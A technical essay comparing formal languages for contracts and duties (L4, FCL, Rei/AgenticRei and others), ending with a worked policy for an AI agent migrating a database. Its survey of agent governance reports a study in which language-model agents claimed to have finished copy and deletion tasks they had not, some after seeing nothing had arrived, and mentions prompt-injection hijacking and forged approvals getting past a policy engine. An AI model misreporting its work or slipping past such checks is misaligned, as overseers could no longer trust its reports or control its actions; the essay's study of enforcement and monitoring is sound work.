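A fallback after LEST usually asks for much the same act as the duty it replaces, only later and at a higher price. In an example from Legalese, a buyer must pay 1,000 within 30 days, or else 1,100 within a further 14. Suppose the buyer does nothing for 30 days and then pays 1,100 on day 35, which is exactly what the fallback requires. The payment is also the first event after the deadline, so it is what reveals that the deadline has passed, and the program takes the LEST branch without examining it. What happens next depends on whether the program then compares the same payment with the fallback:

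- If it does, the contract is fulfilled.
- If it goes on to the next event, the buyer still owes 1,100, now due by day 49.

The documentation does not settle this. Legalese explains that each step in a chain starts reading where the last one stopped, which fits either version. Nearly all the worked examples fit either version too, because the late event in them would not have matched the fallback anyway. In the late-fee example, the buyer pays 1,000 on day 35, which is too little, and 1,100 on day 40. (The comment in the code is that the buyer "must pay again", so fulfilling this contract costs 2,100 in all. A creditor who had kept the first payment would presumably ask only for another 100.)

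The exception is an example in Legalese from the charities law of Jersey. The Commissioner serves a notice on day 1, and the charity has 30 days to take the required steps. If it fails, the Commissioner may deregister it, which puts the charity in breach. In the test, the next event after the notice is the deregistration on day 40. If the program reads that event a second time, the charity is in breach. Otherwise, the Commissioner still has an unused permission to deregister it. The test is labelled as one in which the charity fails to comply, so the expected result is probably a breach, but the tutorial doesn't state the result.

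Until someone runs that test, adding a clock reading avoids the problem. If WAITUNTIL 31 comes before the payment on day 35, the fallback is already active when the payment arrives, and both versions return FULFILLED.

### The printer contract in L4

The following encoding of the printer contract leaves out the declarations of the parties, actions and types. The clock starts on 22 December 2010, so 1 January is day 10.

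```
`the sale` MEANS
    PARTY  Seller
    MUST   `deliver the printer`
    WITHIN 10
    HENCE  (`the payments` RAND `the return`)
    LEST   BREACH BY Seller BECAUSE "no delivery by 1 January"
```

`the payments` MEANS
    PARTY  Buyer
    MUST   `pay the first half`
    WITHIN 0
    HENCE
        PARTY  Buyer
        MUST   `pay the second half`
        WITHIN 30
        HENCE  FULFILLED
        LEST
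            PARTY  Buyer
            MUST   `pay the second half and the fine`
            WITHIN 14
            HENCE  FULFILLED
            LEST   BREACH BY Buyer BECAUSE "second half unpaid"
    LEST   BREACH BY Buyer BECAUSE "nothing paid on receipt"

`the return` MEANS
    PARTY  Buyer
    DO     `return the printer`
    WITHIN 14
    HENCE
        PARTY  Seller
        MUST   `refund the price`
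        WITHIN 7
        HENCE  FULFILLED
        LEST   BREACH BY Seller BECAUSE "no refund"
    LEST   FULFILLED
```

RAND runs two rules in parallel and requires both. The return uses DO because, with MAY, Seller would owe a refund even if Buyer kept the printer. The 30-day deadline for paying the second half should run from delivery, but in this encoding it runs from the first payment. The two start dates coincide only because Buyer must pay the first half on the day of delivery.

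Suppose Seller delivers on day 10, and Buyer pays the first half that day and the second half on day 29, which is 20 January. The last payment fulfils the payment rule. Its date also shows that the 14 days for a return are over, so the return rule ends as well, and the result is FULFILLED. If Buyer had paid the second half on day 20, four days would remain for a return. The program would report the contract as still waiting, although nobody owes anything, until a later event or clock reading closed it.

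If Buyer pays late, the contract goes through these stages:

| Event | What remains |
|---|---|
| Seller delivers, day 10 (1 January) | Buyer must pay the first half that day, and can return the printer within 14 days |
| Buyer pays the first half, day 10 | Buyer must pay the second half within 30 days, and can return the printer within 14 |
| Clock reading, day 41 (1 February) | Buyer must pay the second half and the fine within 14 days |
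| Buyer pays both, day 50 (10 February) | FULFILLED |

In the third row, the clock reading comes one day after the deadline, so the 14 days end on 15 February instead of 14 February. A drafter who can rely on a reading every morning could write WITHIN 13. Without regular readings, the error can be much larger. If the next event after the first payment is a reading on 1 March, the program detects the missed deadline only then and gives Buyer until 15 March to pay the second half and the fine.

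The encoding also determines whether returning the printer cancels the rest of the payment. If Buyer returns it on day 19, Seller must refund the price within 7 days, but Buyer must still pay the second half within 21 days, because rules joined by RAND cannot affect each other. To let a return cancel that payment, the drafter could join the two with ROR, which requires only one of them. But then a Buyer who paid the second half early would lose the right to return the printer, since the contract would already be fulfilled.

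### Who is to blame

The parties can see from a residual obligation what they must do next, but once a contract has failed, they also want to know whose fault it was. In L4, the drafter can name the party at fault in the rule with BREACH BY, and nothing prevents the drafter from naming the wrong one. Blame can also depend on what someone else does. In the Jersey example, a charity that ignores its notice is recorded as in breach only if the Commissioner then deregisters it.

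Legalese's *regulative rules* credits CSL with making the assignment of blame part of the language itself. Every obligation in CSL has a responsible party, and a missed deadline is a breach by that party at that time. When two contracts run side by side, the earlier breach determines the verdict, and if both are breached at the same moment, the verdict blames both parties. For example, suppose Seller must deliver and Buyer must pay on the same day, and neither duty depends on the other. If neither party acts, CSL blames both, but if Seller's deadline is a day earlier, it blames only Seller.

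This method assigns blame for a missed deadline without considering why it was missed. If Seller misses the deadline because Buyer refused to open the door, Seller is to blame unless the contract has a clause about access. A court would also consider Buyer's refusal. Still, two parties who accept the same CSL contract and the same list of events can't disagree about who is to blame under the contract.

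### Deadlines that fire by themselves

*Pacta sunt servanda* (Crafa, Laneve and colleagues, 2023) describes Stipula, which does not need anyone to send clock readings. A Stipula contract is always in a named state, and the state determines which functions each party can call. A call can also schedule an event, which runs some instructions at a set time if the contract is then in a specified state.

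For the printer, the first payment would move the contract to a state such as "half paid" and schedule an event for 30 days later. If Buyer pays the rest in time, the contract leaves that state and the event has no effect. If not, the event moves the contract to "late", and the 14 days for the fine start on the right day. Stipula has no operator for obligation, so a contract expresses what Buyer may do through the functions available in the current state, and what Buyer must do through events that penalise Buyer for not doing it.

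A Stipula contract can also hold money. If Buyer had paid a deposit into it, the event could transfer the fine to Seller, so the contract would enforce the penalty instead of reporting that it is due.

Scheduled events make it harder to analyse a contract in advance. A drafter might want to check that every clause can take effect, since a penalty that can never apply is probably a mistake. *Decidability Problems for Micro-Stipula* (Delzanno, Laneve and colleagues, 2025) proves that no program can check this for every contract written in a small core of the language. The problem remains undecidable if every event is scheduled for a later time, and also if every event is due immediately. It becomes decidable for contracts whose events are all due immediately if no state is the starting point for both a function and an event.

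That case doesn't help with the printer contract, whose events lie 30 and 14 days ahead. But the result concerns what a single program could do for all contracts. The printer contract has no loops, so a program can check its few possible courses and find any clause that never applies. The result matters more for contracts that can repeat without limit, such as a lease that runs until someone gives notice.

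### Checking a contract before anyone signs it

C-O ("contract-oriented") Diagrams are designed for this sort of advance checking. Each box in a diagram contains a clause, with its bearer, conditions, time allowed and a reference to its reparation. The boxes combine into sequences, alternatives and sets of clauses that must all hold. Times can be absolute or relative to another clause, the two kinds of deadline that L4 has no syntax for.

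A program translates the diagram into timed automata, which are state machines with continuously running clocks that transitions can test or reset to zero. In the printer contract, delivery would reset a clock *x*. The transition for an ordinary second payment would require *x* ≤ 30, and the one to "late" would require *x* > 30. A model checker can then search all possible runs. Buyer might pay at any of infinitely many moments, but whether a timed automaton can reach a given state is still decidable, because the checker can group clock values that allow the same transitions.

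Seller and Buyer could ask, for instance, whether the contract can reach a state in which Buyer has returned the printer and still owes the second half. For the L4 version above, translated in this way, the answer would be yes, and the checker would produce a sequence of events that leads to that state. The parties would learn of the gap before it cost anyone €100. Díaz, Cambronero and colleagues tried the method on two case studies and found problems in both specifications (*Specification and Verification of Normative Texts Using C-O Diagrams*, 2014).

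### Powers to change what is owed

In all these notations, the gap about returns remains awkward to fill, because the contract has to let one party end an obligation already in force. Sharifi, Parvizimosaed and colleagues (2020) made this a basic notion in *Symboleo*, the language GPT-4o had to write in Zitouni and colleagues' experiment. A power in Symboleo entitles a party to create, suspend, resume or end an obligation, or to terminate the whole contract. In a meat sale contract, for example, the seller can suspend delivery if the buyer hasn't paid.

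A power lets a party change what is owed, which a permission to act does not do by itself. A Buyer with permission to return the printer does nothing wrong by sending it back, but the return does not affect the second instalment unless a rule provides for that. The drafter could give Buyer a power to end the instalment, on the condition that Buyer has returned the printer within 14 days.

Each obligation in Symboleo also has its own life cycle, with separate final states for fulfilled, violated and discharged obligations. A Buyer who returned the printer would therefore be recorded as released from the second payment, which neither of the sets Force and State could express. Obligations can also be suspended. If Seller stops deliveries because Buyer is behind on payments, the delivery dates pass without a violation, and Seller's duty resumes once Buyer has paid.

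## Policy languages that give AI agents duties as well as permissions

Companies that deploy AI agents often control them with a policy engine, a program that checks each action an agent attempts and allows or blocks it. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, 2026) argue that this is not enough, because company rules often also require something after the action. For example, an agent that installs software on a server may have to tell the security officer. Their system, AgenticRei, attaches such duties to permissions. It builds on Rei, a policy language that Kagal, Finin and Joshi designed for networks of mobile devices and described in *A Policy Language for a Pervasive Computing Environment* (2003).

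### How a permission creates a duty

AgenticRei stands between an agent and its tools. When the agent tries to call a tool or send a message to another agent, AgenticRei takes three steps:

1. It reduces the attempt to a subject, an action and a resource, such as "agent 7, install software, server 12".
2. It looks up the rules that apply, which yield a verdict and any duties that come with it.
3. It either blocks the action, or lets it proceed and adds a description of the duties to the result that the agent receives.

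AgenticRei blocks an action if no rule permits it or if the engine fails. The language model that drives the agent has no part in this decision, so AgenticRei still blocks a forbidden action even if a malicious instruction hidden in an email leads the model to attempt it.

In the software policy, one rule permits agents to install software on the company's managed machines. A property called "provision" links this permission to an obligation to notify the chief information security officer. When an agent installs a database, for example, AgenticRei permits the installation, registers the obligation to notify, and returns the obligation with the tool's result. A separate component, the ObligationManager, gives the obligation a deadline and triggers an escalation if the agent misses it.

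It is not quite clear which event creates the duty. Under Kagal's *Rei Ontology Specifications, Ver 2.0*, a provision becomes active only after someone has used the permission. AgenticRei, however, registers the duty before it returns the tool's result, so the agent may still owe a notice even if the installation fails.

Joshi and colleagues built a prototype and measured its speed on a single machine. Each decision, including the search for duties, took less than 10 milliseconds, which is fast enough to check every tool call. The rule query itself took less than 1 millisecond. The prototype only simulates credential verification. It checks whether a credential names a trusted issuer but not whether the issuer signed it, so a forged approval naming a trusted issuer would pass. Joshi and colleagues had not yet connected the prototype to the software that runs agents in production, and they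 did not test whether agents fulfil their duties.

### The payments policy

Their longest example governs an agent that makes payments for a bank. Its main rules are:

- The agent must not make a high-value payment on its own.
- The agent may make a payment that the treasury authority has approved.
- That permission carries a duty to file a currency transaction report with FinCEN, the US office that deals with financial crime, within 15 days.
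- The agent need not file the report if the other party to the payment is exempt.

The last rule is a dispensation, Rei's term for a waiver of an obligation. In Kagal and colleagues' example, a man no longer has to pay alimony once his former wife remarries. A dispensation ends a duty without a violation, much as Symboleo's powers do.

Two named priorities settle the conflicts. The approved-payment permission overrides the prohibition, and the dispensation overrides the duty to report. Rei also offers a cruder method, which gives one group of rules precedence throughout a policy, but neither setting would work here. Giving precedence to permissions and obligations would require the agent to file reports even on exempt parties, while giving it to prohibitions and dispensations would forbid high-value payments even with approval. The policy therefore needs a separate priority for each conflict,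 like the priorities between rules in Governatori's language.

Taken on its own, the printed policy gives these results:

| Payment | Verdict | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|
| High value, no approval | Blocked | No |
| High value, approved | Allowed | Yes |
| High value, approved, exempt party | Allowed | No |
| Low value, no approval | Blocked | No |
| Low value, approved | Allowed | Yes |

The last two rows are probably not what Joshi and colleagues intend. They describe the report as due on permitted payments above the legal reporting threshold, but their rules omit the threshold and make the duty depend on the treasury's approval. Low-value payments fail without approval because the policy permits only approved payments and blocks everything else. This is easy to fix by adding a permission for small payments and a condition for the threshold. But the example shows that a duty attached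 to a permission inherits that permission's conditions, whether or not they suit the duty.

Joshi and colleagues value the policy partly because it makes the limit on the agent's autonomy explicit. Raising the limit requires changing a rule, which leaves a record. The categories that the rules mention are less well protected, because anyone who can add a customer to the list of exempt parties can waive the duty without changing the policy. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, measured the same weakness in policies for sharing data between companies. Of the 90 edits they tried, six only reclassified a data field. All six changed what the policy authorised and narrowed a duty, and a tool that looks for changes in policy text let all six through. Lee and Lee conclude that agents may draft but must never publish the policies that bind them, and that reclassifying data should count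 as writing policy.

### The missing deadline and reparation

The 15-day limit appears in the printed policy only as a comment, which the rules do not use, so someone has to give the deadline to the ObligationManager separately. Two banks could load the same policy and enforce different deadlines, and an auditor who checked only the rules would not notice. The software policy contains no time limit.

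The policies also contain no reparation. If the agent misses a deadline, the escalation alerts someone but gives the agent no new duty. The rules leave open whether the agent must still file the late report.

Rei itself can express more than this. Kagal's specification gives every obligation an optional "ending constraint", which closes the period for fulfilling it, and an optional "sanction", which can be a new obligation. The author of the payments policy could have written:

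```
ex:Report  a deontic:Obligation ;
    deontic:actor             ex:Agent ;
    deontic:action            ex:FileReport ;
    deontic:endingConstraint  ex:FifteenDaysPassed ;
    deontic:sanction          ex:ReportLateAndExplain .
```

Since the sanction can have its own sanction, Rei can express a reparation chain, as CL does. The first obligation ends when its ending constraint becomes true, so it isn't perdurant, and the sanction has to restate the duty to file. Rei's basic constraints only test whether a fact is present, so another program must count the days and record that 15 have passed. The AgenticRei prototype's feature list includes dispensations and priorities but not sanctions.

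### Can Rego and Cedar express duties?

Rego and Cedar are widely used languages for access rules. Joshi and colleagues call obligations "structurally inexpressible" in engines of this kind, but they describe a workaround in which the policy author writes a separate rule that checks whether the required event has already happened, and links it to the other rules by hand. For the software policy, this rule might allow an installation only if the agent has reported its previous one.

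The workaround turns the duty into a condition on the agent's next action. If the agent never installs anything again, it can skip the last notice without anyone finding out. A company could close this gap with a program that queries the engine every minute for installations that are more than an hour old and still unreported. The rule would then state the duty and its deadline, while other software kept the log and tracked the time. AgenticRei similarly tracks deadlines outside the rules, in its ObligationManager.

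Neither language has a construct for obligations, so the claim is right about the notation, but it understates what a system built on them can enforce. Rei's advantage is that it links each duty to the permission that created it. A dispensation can then cancel the duty, and an auditor can look up all the duties that arose in a month. With the workaround, the policy author has to build these links for every rule.

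AgenticRei is not the only system that returns duties with a verdict. XACML, an older access control standard, can too, but Joshi and colleagues object that it treats the duties as instructions to the enforcing program and does not track them afterwards. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes an architecture in which every policy decision comes with a set of obligations, possibly empty, that stay attached when one agent delegates work to another.

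Some work on agents uses the word "obligation" for conditions like those in the workaround. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) defines five such obligations, one of which requires someone to approve a destructive action, such as a deletion, before the agent performs it. This is really a prohibition with an exception, since an agent that deletes a file with approval has complied and has no further duty.

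### Evidence that an agent did its duty

Joshi and colleagues distinguish issuing a duty from fulfilling it. AgenticRei guarantees that a duty is issued, because it registers the duty whatever the agent does. Whether the duty is fulfilled depends on how the agent behaves, and AgenticRei can only track the deadline and leave a record for auditors.

A program can carry out some duties itself. Data-sharing agreements may require a company to anonymise records before releasing them, and Lee and Lee translate such duties into filters on an agent's tool calls. With the filter, protected fields reached the model in none of the 105 test cases. When only the prompt stated the duty, they reached it in all 105, because an instruction to a model cannot keep data from reaching it. The filter covers only the fields it names, and sensitive values elsewhere got through in all seven cases that tested this.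 AgenticRei could similarly send the security officer's notice itself instead of asking the agent to. Joshi and colleagues plan to automate enforcement as far as possible.

For other duties, AgenticRei's developers propose signed receipts. The security officer's system would issue a digitally signed statement that it had received the notice, and AgenticRei would store the statement with the duty. A single query could then list each duty with its deadline and receipt. FinCEN could sign for currency reports in the same way. The work is still in progress, and the method needs the recipient's cooperation. If a recipient refuses to sign, the agent appears to be in violation. A receipt also proves only that a report arrived, not that it was accurate.

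*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) adds that a receipt can go out of date. If an agent writes a record, gets a receipt and later reverses the change with approval, the receipt is still genuine but no longer shows that the task is done.

*TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) produces receipts inside the system that controls the agent. Before the agent starts, the program turns the user's request into a contract that lists what the agent may do, what it must do, where it may get missing details such as a recipient's address, and how to verify each result. Every duty is pending, active, verified or waived. A duty to send a report becomes verified only if the tool call succeeded, the agent sent the right file to the right person, and any other observable conditions hold. The agent cannot report success until every mandatory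 duty is verified or waived. The program is mainly meant to stop hidden instructions from hijacking an agent, and none of 1,349 attacks in two benchmarks succeeded. But it has no state for a violated duty, so if every attempt to send the report fails, the duty stays active.

The agent's own word is poor evidence. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, gave agents based on seven language models two tasks in a live storage service with several sites. One was to copy a file to a particular site, and the other was to delete a file everywhere. Each task had a deadline of 30 seconds. A program outside the agent's control read the state of the service every three seconds to determine whether the agent had met it. Orzechowski and colleagues then compared this verdict with four simpler ways to decide whether a task was complete:

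| Basis for the decision | Late or failed copies accepted (of 23) | Timely copies not accepted (of 33) | Late or failed deletions accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| No failed calls or health alarms | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| Another model reads the transcript | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One check when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The model that read transcripts accepted no failures, but it also accepted none of the 40 successful deletions. Checking the service once worked well for copies and badly for deletions.

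In 20 of the 21 false reports about copies, the agent had made at least one check. Some agents saw that nothing had arrived and reported success anyway, while others took the acceptance of the transfer request as proof of delivery. Telling agents the exact target and deadline reduced violations from 23 to 8 in 56 trials, but they still reported completion in six of those eight cases. A log of what the agent says it did is therefore not enough to establish that a duty was fulfilled.

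### Agents that weigh the penalty

AgenticRei leaves the agent no choice about prohibited actions, but the agent can still neglect a duty. The original version of Rei allowed for such neglect: each obligation could list the effects of meeting it and of not meeting it, and the agent could compare them before deciding whether to comply.

Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, build that comparison into the agent's planning. They extend AOPL, a language for stating what an agent may and must do, with penalties. The rule that a self-driving car must stop for pedestrians, for example, looks like this:

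```
r6(L): obl(stop(L)) if pedestrians_are_crossing(L)
penalty(r6(L), 3)
```

The car incurs three penalty points at every time step in which the rule applies and the car does not stop. A planning program totals the penalties and the travel time for each possible plan. In emergency mode it minimises time first and penalties second. Otherwise it minimises penalties first.

In one example, a car must cross a small town where a school bus has stopped on one route. The emergency plan takes 30 units of time and incurs 15 penalty points for speeding and ignoring a "Do not enter" sign. In the ordinary plan, the car waits for the bus, takes 67 units and incurs no penalty. To keep an emergency from justifying harm to people, Tummala and Inclezan give the rules about pedestrians and school buses a penalty of 50 and forbid any plan that incurs it, so the car stops for pedestrians even in an emergency.

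This treats most penalties as prices, as Hvitved did with the late fine. The points matter only for choosing between plans and create no later duties. A driver who ignores the sign does not have to pay a fine or report the offence.

AOPL obligations are also punctual, meaning the agent must act in the same time step the rule applies. If the payments agent had to file its report whenever a payment was unreported, it would start to incur penalty points at once. To allow 15 days, the policy author has to write the rule so that it applies only after the deadline has passed. The agent then incurs the penalty at each step until it files. A regulator can use this to impose a daily fine without writing a separate obligation for each day.

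### Deadlines and duties after a failure

Orzechowski and colleagues use contracts that state a deadline and what happens if it is missed. If the agent caused the failure, for instance by giving a site's display name where the service needs an internal identifier, the control program supplies the identifier and has the agent try again. If the service is slow, the program waits and checks again. Later success does not change the first verdict, so the record separates tasks completed on time, completed after a violation, and never verified as complete. These outcomes are close to strong compliance, weak compliance and non-compliance, respectively.

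To test recovery, the researchers delayed transfers by 35 seconds, so none could meet the 30-second deadline. All 56 first attempts counted as violations. After further attempts or waiting, 53 of the copies were complete, and the system reported the other three as unverified. For the two models with billing data, this control added between 5% and 17% to the cost of running the model.

The contract names the agent as the party that owes the result, even when the service causes the delay. CSL has the same weakness. Orzechowski and colleagues look for the cause separately, but use it only to choose between waiting and retrying. The recovery is also a second chance rather than a reparation, because the user gets the same copy later with nothing to make up for the delay.

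Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, give a robot an explicit duty after a failure. Governatori is one of the authors, and the rules use his connective ⊗. In a simulation, a robot arm pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells, and one rule reads:

cube ⇒<sub>O</sub> ¬in_cell(4) ⊗ exit_cell(4)

The robot must keep the cube out of the centre cell. If it fails, it must move the cube out, and its goal changes to the nearest legal cell. With these rules, the robot kept the cube out of forbidden cells in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times as often as a robot that ignored them. It failed in the other runs partly because it misjudged the cube's position from camera images. Adding a safety margin around the forbidden cell raised the success rate to 88.7%.

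None of the robot's rules has a deadline measured in time, so a robot that leaves the cube in the centre cell for a minute hasn't yet violated its duty to remove it. The measure of success also excludes that duty. It covers only strong compliance, so any entry into a forbidden cell counts as a failure, even if the robot then moves the cube out. One variant of the robot resembles the car in an emergency, because it accepts a violation that brings the cube more than half a cell's width closer to its goal.

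*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a program that tries to prevent violations by checking the actions an in-car assistant proposes. The program estimates the state of the car after those actions and, if they would break a rule, adds actions to correct the problem. This works when the program can predict the result, but not when an action fails unexpectedly. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) develops a logic in which actions create obligations, as a permitted installation does in AgenticRei. It leaves violations and reparations to future work.

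A failed task can also leave several duties in different states. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* considers an agent that must retire an old storage object and then activate its replacement. If the activation fails, a compensating action may limit the damage, but the agent still owes the activation. Repeating every step after a timeout could duplicate an action, while stopping everything could leave unrelated duties unfinished. The agent needs a record of what it still owes, what has happened, and what evidence would allow it to act again.

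## Writing down what an agent owes from the start of a task to its failure

Consider a constructed example. A company lets a software agent move a production database to a new version, under this policy:

- The agent starts the migration at 10:00 and must tell the database's owner within one minute.
- It must keep its action log on throughout.
- It must remove its temporary credential, which lets it write to the database, by 12:00.
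- If the migration fails, it must restore the snapshot, a copy of the database from just before the start, within 15 minutes.
- Failing that, it must alert the on-call engineer within 5 more minutes.
- Failing that, the human operator must disable the agent within 10 more minutes.

### Classifying the clauses

| Duty | Bearer | Kind | What brings it into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the owner | Agent | Achievement, non-preemptive, perdurant | The migration starts |
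| Keep the log on | Agent | Maintenance | The migration starts |
| Remove the credential | Agent | Achievement, non-preemptive, perdurant | The migration starts |
| Restore the snapshot | Agent | Achievement, non-preemptive, perdurant | The migration fails |
| Alert the engineer | Agent | Achievement, non-preemptive | The agent violates the duty to restore |
| Disable the agent | Operator | Achievement, non-preemptive | The agent violates the duty to alert |

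The policy leaves some of these entries to the modeller. "Throughout" needs an end time, and 12:00 is a sensible one because the log then also covers any recovery. The policy doesn't specify whether the agent still owes a notice, a removal or a restoration after missing the deadline. The table treats them as still owed, since a forgotten credential is still a risk at 12:05.

A maintenance obligation to have no temporary credential from 12:00 onwards is closer to what the company wants than an achievement obligation, whose content has to be true only once. If the achievement obligation is preemptive, the agent fulfils it by having had no credential at 9:00, before it received one. If it is non-preemptive, that earlier state doesn't count, but an agent that gives up its credential at 10:30 and obtains another at 10:35 still complies. A credential that expires at noon would be better still,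 because the company would not have to rely on the agent.

### The policy as reparation chains

The policy needs four rules in FCL. The subscripts that identify the bearer of each obligation come from the earlier version of FCL for contracts, because the 2014 operators have no place for them. [OANPP] differs from [OANPNP] only in that it marks the obligation as perdurant.

- started ⇒ [OANPP]<sub>agent</sub> owner told
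- started ⇒ [OM]<sub>agent</sub> log on
- started ⇒ [OANPP]<sub>agent</sub> credential removed
- failed ⇒ [OANPP]<sub>agent</sub> restored ⊗ [OANPNP]<sub>agent</sub> alerted ⊗ [OANPNP]<sub>operator</sub> disabled

The rules contain no times, so to follow the migration as it runs, the program needs a timer that adds an entry to the event log whenever a time limit expires. If the migration fails at 10:40, for example, the timer adds "time for restoring is over" at 10:55. The entry for the failure must also put "not restored" and "not alerted" into the state. The program needs both statements to move along the chain, and without them a "restored" left over from last month's failure could count as restoring the database today.

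### The policy in L4

The L4 version measures time in minutes from 10:00, so 12:00 is minute 120. It leaves out the type signatures.

```
DECLARE Actor IS ONE OF Agent, Operator, Monitor
DECLARE `Migration Result` IS ONE OF Succeeded, Failed

`the notice` MEANS
    PARTY  Agent
    MUST   `tell the owner`
    WITHIN 1
    HENCE  FULFILLED
    LEST   BREACH BY Agent BECAUSE "owner not told"

`the log` MEANS
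    PARTY  Agent
    SHANT  `switch off the log`
    WITHIN 120
    HENCE  FULFILLED
    LEST   BREACH BY Agent BECAUSE "log switched off"

`the credential` MEANS
    PARTY  Agent
    MUST   `remove the credential`
    WITHIN 120
    HENCE  FULFILLED
    LEST   BREACH BY Agent BECAUSE "credential still active"

`the recovery` MEANS
    PARTY  Monitor
    MUST   `report the result` result
    WITHIN 120
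    HENCE  `what follows` result
    LEST   BREACH BY Monitor BECAUSE "no result reported"

GIVEN result IS A `Migration Result`
`what follows` MEANS
    CONSIDER result
    WHEN Succeeded THEN FULFILLED
    WHEN Failed THEN
        PARTY  Agent
        MUST   `restore the snapshot`
        WITHIN 15
        HENCE  FULFILLED
        LEST
            PARTY  Agent
            MUST   `alert the engineer`
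            WITHIN 5
            HENCE  FULFILLED
            LEST
                PARTY  Operator
                MUST   `disable the agent`
                WITHIN 10
                HENCE  FULFILLED
                LEST   BREACH BY Operator BECAUSE "agent not disabled"
```

An L4 event consists of a party, an action and a time, but a failed migration is not an action by any party. The encoding therefore adds a party that the policy does not mention, a program that monitors the database and reports the result. The next duty depends on that report. Legalese uses the same method for appeals against a charity regulator. The Royal Court's action includes its ruling, and the next duty depends on whether the court quashes or varies the regulator's decision.

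L4 also has no way to express a duty to keep something true. It can only forbid the act that would make that thing false, and Legalese treats a prohibition as maintained as long as the party does not perform the act. If the log stops because its disk is full, there is no breach under L4, because nobody switched the log off. In FCL, the same failure violates the maintenance obligation, provided that something records that the log is off.

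If the four rules were joined with RAND, an agent that told the owner at 10:02 would put the whole contract in breach. *Deontics and Time in Contracts*, by Watt, Goodenough and Wong, gives a formal semantics for an earlier version of L4 in which execution stops at a breach. The breach state records only who is at fault, so all other active duties disappear. A notice one minute late would therefore cancel the duty to restore the database, even if the migration had not yet failed. To avoid this, the company can evaluate the four rules separately against the same events.

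Following the migration live also poses a practical problem. L4 rules can be published as a web service, but according to Legalese, a published rule cannot take events as input because events cannot be expressed in a request. The monitoring program would have to send plain numbers, such as the minute of the failure, and the published rule would have to build the events from them.

### Three timelines

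In each timeline, the agent tells the owner at 10:01, the monitor reports a failure at 10:40, and the log stays on. In the first, the agent restores the snapshot at 10:50 and removes the credential at 11:25. In the second, it alerts the engineer at 10:58, restores the snapshot at 11:20, and removes the credential at 11:25. In the third, the agent crashes at 10:40 and no event follows the monitor's report.

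The table gives the verdicts on the recovery. The verdicts for the ⊗ rules assume that a timer adds the entries for expired time limits.

| Timeline | ⊗ rules | L4 with a clock reading every minute | L4 without clock readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restored at 10:50 | Strongly compliant | FULFILLED at 10:50 | FULFILLED at 10:50 |
| Alert at 10:58, restored at 11:20 | Weakly compliant: violation at 10:55, repaired at 10:58 | FULFILLED at 10:58 | Either FULFILLED at 10:58, or Operator must disable the agent by 11:30 |
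| Crash, then nothing | Not compliant: violations at 10:55, 11:00 and 11:10 | BREACH BY Operator at 11:13 | Agent must restore the snapshot within 15 minutes |

The result in the second row is uncertain because L4's documentation does not specify whether the event that reveals a missed deadline can also satisfy the fallback. If it can, the alert at 10:58 fulfils the contract. If not, the agent owes another alert by 11:03. The next event, the database's restoration at 11:20, comes too late and triggers the last fallback. The operator then has until 11:30 to disable the agent, even though it has alerted the engineer and restored the database.

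A clock reading at 10:56 prevents this. But as in the printer contract, each reading makes the next deadline slightly late, and the delays add up in a longer chain. In the third timeline, the agent has until 11:01 to send the alert and the operator has until 11:12 to disable it, although the policy sets 11:00 and 11:10.

### A failed task is not a violation

In the first timeline, the agent is rightly judged strongly compliant even though the migration failed, because the policy never requires the migration to succeed. A migration can fail because a disk is full or a connection drops, and an agent that restores the database ten minutes later has met its obligations. "Failed" therefore belongs to the left of the arrow, as an ordinary condition. The first duty the agent can violate in the recovery is the duty to restore the database, so a reparation can be owed only after the agent violates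 that duty.

It is easy to get this wrong, because "migrate, or else restore, or else alert" is a natural way to describe the policy. As a chain it would be:

started ⇒ O migrated ⊗ O restored ⊗ O alerted ⊗ O disabled

The rule for merging norms produces this chain if somebody adds the norm "the agent must complete the migration" to the policy. The first timeline then becomes only weakly compliant, and a manager who counts violations could no longer distinguish an agent that ignores its duties from one that works with unreliable disks. The second timeline's status also changes if the company uses Governatori's stricter definition of repair. In the correct encoding, the alert directly repairs the missed restoration, so the timeline is weakly compliant under both definitions. In the wrong encoding, only a timely restoration could have repaired the failed migration, so the timeline is non-compliant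 under the stricter definition.

In L4 the same mistake delays the recovery. Suppose the drafter writes that the agent MUST complete the migration WITHIN 120, LEST it must restore the snapshot. The monitor's report at 10:40 does not match the duty to complete the migration, so the program skips the report. The duty to restore begins only when an event shows that noon has passed, at least 80 minutes after the failure.

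A company may want to make success a duty, for example if the owner has paid for a finished migration by 11:00. But a failure at 10:40 would not violate that duty, since the agent could try again. The violation would occur at 11:00 if the migration were still unfinished. The duty to restore would still need its own rule, triggered by the failure.

FCL expresses the distinction directly. L4 can express it only if a party reports failures. AgenticRei has more difficulty, because it looks up duties only when an agent attempts an action, so a failure doesn't trigger a lookup. Joshi and colleagues apply the same checks to messages between agents, so the monitor could send the failure as a message, and the duty to restore could be attached to the permission to send it. But AgenticRei attaches the description of a duty to the result of the action that created it, so the monitor would receive the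 description, and something else would have to pass it on to the agent that owes the restoration.

### What the fallback replaces

At 10:59 in the second timeline, the database is still broken, but in L4 the agent has no remaining duty to restore it, because the alert fulfilled the last active duty. The restoration at 11:20 is therefore voluntary. Legalese provides a command that draws a rule's possible paths as a diagram. A reviewer could spot the gap there as a path from the alert to FULFILLED that contains no restoration.

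The perdurant label in the FCL version keeps the restoration owed, but the verdict does not depend on whether it ever happens, because the alert is the only reparation in the chain. If the agent alerts the engineer at 10:58 and nobody ever restores the database, the trace is weakly compliant, like that of the printer buyer who pays the fine but not the price. The drafter of the printer contract could combine the two sums in one link, but a link has only one deadline, and the late restoration needs more time than the urgent alert. The modeller therefore has to list the late restoration as a second reparation with its own time limit.

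In L4 the drafter has to restate the duty next to the alert:

```
LEST
    (PARTY  Agent
     MUST   `alert the engineer`
     WITHIN 5
     HENCE  FULFILLED
     LEST   `the operator's duty`)
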